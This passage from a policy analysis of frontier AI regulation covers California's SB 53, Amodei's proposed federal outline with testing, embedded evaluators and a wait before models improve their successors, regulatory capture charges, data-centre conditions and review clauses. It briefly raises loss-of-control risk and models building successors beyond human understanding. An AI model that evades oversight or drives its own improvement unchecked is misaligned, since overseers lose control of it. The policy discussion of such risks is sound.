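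*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies, which hold most of the expertise, disclose evidence that could support a later law. Officials can then check what companies say. The report doesn't see SB 53 as the final rule, and it lists what California still needs, including a stronger supply of evaluators, enough information on serious incidents, and an answer to AI that automates AI research.

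The defence is reasonable for the safety plans but weaker for the penalties. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's is 3%. The publicity from a lawsuit by California's attorney general would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped provisions on safety and liability.

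An audit of safety practices can also confirm that a company ran every test in its plan, but the plan may leave out an important test. Payment can bias evaluators too. Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That condition rules out paying directly for a favorable result, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

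Two laws California passed in 2026 create a registry of certified AI auditors and a standards commission, and registration becomes mandatory on 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The laws do not yet require any model to be audited. Illinois has required audits while the profession is still forming, so it will get reports sooner, but some of them will probably be poor. California's registry could raise their quality if Illinois accepted its certificates.

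It is too early to say whether any of this has made models safer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its clearest effect so far is that New York and Illinois took up its approach. Its duty to follow a published plan will be easier to judge once the attorney general has brought a case.

### Amodei's legislative outline

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the outline of a much more demanding federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower progress at the frontier in general.

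Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test every frontier model for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other risks. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

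The speed limit would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Developers already use their models to write code and filter data for the next ones. Amodei worries about the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor and that one builds another without people understanding the process, and the limit is a response to that worry.

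The principles on assessment and testing would fill gaps in most of the laws described above. They replace voluntary testing with a duty, and they cover internal use, where the EU's position is arguable. Covering internal use matters because a law that applied only from release would never cover a model that a company kept internal. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

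The outline also sets a much lower bar for blocking a model than Anthropic's October draft did, and it drops the broad override of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. But a bill is harder to write than an outline, and lobbyists will concentrate on how much risk is unacceptable and who decides.

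Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is among the critics who think the outline asks for too little. Lifland supports the first three principles and agrees that the government should be able to block models, even though its decisions will be contested. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain, and it generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research now to seek one.

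Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control systems much more capable than people. A domestic law can provide most of the time needed if a year or two of careful work is enough, but if it takes much longer, even a perfectly enforced American law would fail once foreign developers caught up.

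Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separated today's from a dangerous one, the six waits would total 84 days. Still, the wait shows that a company can run such a rule, which nobody had tried before.

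Congress may take up the subject in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. One professor expects the administration to veto whatever passes, while another thinks some Republicans might now cooperate (both quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's plan on the day it appeared. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks wrote that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and does not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

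Sacks had been more specific in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which set its threshold at 10^25 operations. He wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He estimated that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

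The argument about fixed costs is right at some thresholds and wrong at others. Suppose that assessments, outside tests and reports cost a developer $5 million a year, and that computing costs the same as in the South Korean example, about $14 million for 10^25 operations:

| Training computation | Approximate cost of computing | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 36% |
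| 10^26 | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |

A safety duty that adds a third to the computing bill could stop a start-up from training a model at all, but the duty adds almost nothing to the bill for a model trained with 10^27 operations. Legislators can therefore answer most of this objection through the scope of the law, as California did by reserving its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. They can also vary the duties by company size, since an incident report costs a small company very little.

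Raising the threshold would exempt more of the smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. When a business customises another company's model, the fairest rule is to leave the testing of basic capabilities to the company that trained it, and to give the business duties only if it makes the model substantially more capable.

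Another version of the charge concerns who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition pushes companies towards recklessness, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to go public. A slowdown designed by the leading company may keep it ahead, whatever its motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

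Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the outline, that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn charges of capture. The November essay warns against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can endanger everyone. Neither statement proves anything about motive, and the text of a bill is a better guide. The October draft looked more like capture, because it would have overridden some state laws and made it hard for the government to block a model. The November outline would let officials stop Anthropic's own releases and leaves states free to go further. If the eventual bill looks like the October draft, Karpf's suspicion will have been justified.

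Companies can also capture regulation by preventing it. The lobbying that weakened SB 53 served the industry too, and so does the voluntary accord that the leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new federal laws and no real enforcement. A legislature can still use a good idea from someone with a stake in the outcome by having other people write the definitions, check the costs and appoint the evaluators.

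### Conditions on data centres and cloud services

Governments give AI companies land, tax relief, faster permits and time on public computers, and can attach conditions to this support. Conditions on energy and water are routine. Brazil, for example, tied its tax relief for data centres to clean electricity and limits on water use. A further condition could require any data-centre customer training a model with more than 10^25 operations to give the national evaluation body access to the model before release. The US government included a looser version of this condition in Executive Order 14141, but the order did not last long enough to show how it would work, so conditions on models remain untested.

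The best design depends on what the operator of a data centre can observe, which varies with the service it sells:

| Service | What the operator can usually observe | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Space and power for a customer's own machines | Electricity use, heat, deliveries of equipment, who enters the building, the volume of network traffic | What the machines are computing |
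| Rented servers | Also the number and type of chips, the hours of use, and who pays | The training data, the weights and the model's answers, unless the customer allows it |
| A model offered through the operator's own platform | Also requests and answers, if the contract lets it keep or inspect them | How the developer trained the model, and what it can do when nobody has asked |

An operator that rents out servers can work out the most computation a customer could have used. If a customer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below South Korea's. The customer may have used less than that to train any one model, because it may have trained twenty small models or spent half the time answering users' questions. If a customer spreads one training run over several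 operators, each operator sees only part of the computation.

An operator cannot tell from any of these records whether a model is dangerous, so it makes no sense to ask operators to certify that their customers' models are safe.

Operators could still verify who their large customers are, tell the regulator when a customer's computing use passes a set amount, protect the servers that hold a model's weights, and cut off a customer when the regulator orders it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines for cloud companies with foreign customers. Operators' records would also let officials check developers' own figures, on which compute thresholds now depend. The records might also help enforce a cap on the computing that companies use for AI research. Lifland prefers such a cap to rules based on a model's capabilities.

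One drawback of reporting requirements is the loss of privacy, since banks and hospitals also rent large numbers of servers and may not want the state to know when. A high reporting threshold would exempt nearly all of them. A stronger objection is that companies will take their business to a country without such conditions. They will do so if the conditions are attached to any single permit or tax break, but they are less likely to leave over conditions on public computing time, because it is free or cheap and developers will accept a good deal of paperwork to get it. Because companies can move, conditions on infrastructure work better as a supplement to a law like the AI Act, which applies wherever they train, than as a replacement for one.

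### Public purchasing and review dates

A government that can't pass a law can still set safety requirements in its purchasing contracts. Japan's national AI statute requires almost nothing, but its procurement guideline sets detailed requirements for suppliers. A ministry's contract for a chatbot could require the supplier to hand over the developer's test results for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It could also let the ministry suspend the service if the developer withheld the test results or information about an incident.

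Such terms need no legislation and bind foreign companies through ordinary contract law. But they may put off small suppliers, who resell models they didn't train and can't get the test results. They also reach only companies that want government contracts. Ministries could reduce both problems by using identical terms, so that a developer could prepare one file for all of them and resellers could pass it on. It is unknown whether the Japanese rules have changed how developers test their models, and a developer could satisfy most of the rules by improving the product that ministries use.

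The last remedy is to require a review of a law's thresholds by a set date. Its effect depends heavily on what happens if nobody carries out the review. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions still fit and to send recommendations to the legislature, which may ignore them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold itself, which is quicker but leaves the decision to officials who may be under pressure to do nothing.

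A stronger version would have the threshold change on a set date unless the legislature voted otherwise. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, as in the South Korean example, a threshold reviewed every three years would be eight times too high by the next review. A threshold that halved automatically each January would keep pace on that assumption. If progress were slower, or if ordinary companies began to cross the threshold as Sacks fears, legislators would have a reason to vote to stop the automatic change.

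A published schedule of revisions answers the usual objection that companies can't plan around a rule that keeps changing, and it is more predictable than an emergency amendment after an accident. If the duty expired on the review date, its opponents could end it just by delaying the vote, so the law needs to specify carefully what happens if no vote is held by then.

Japan provides some evidence that review clauses work. Officials outlined binding duties and penalties about 18 months after the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, which required a review. Alarm about models that can find and exploit software flaws probably contributed more than the clause did. But because the law already planned for its own revision, ministers could propose penalties without having to admit that omitting them had been a mistake.
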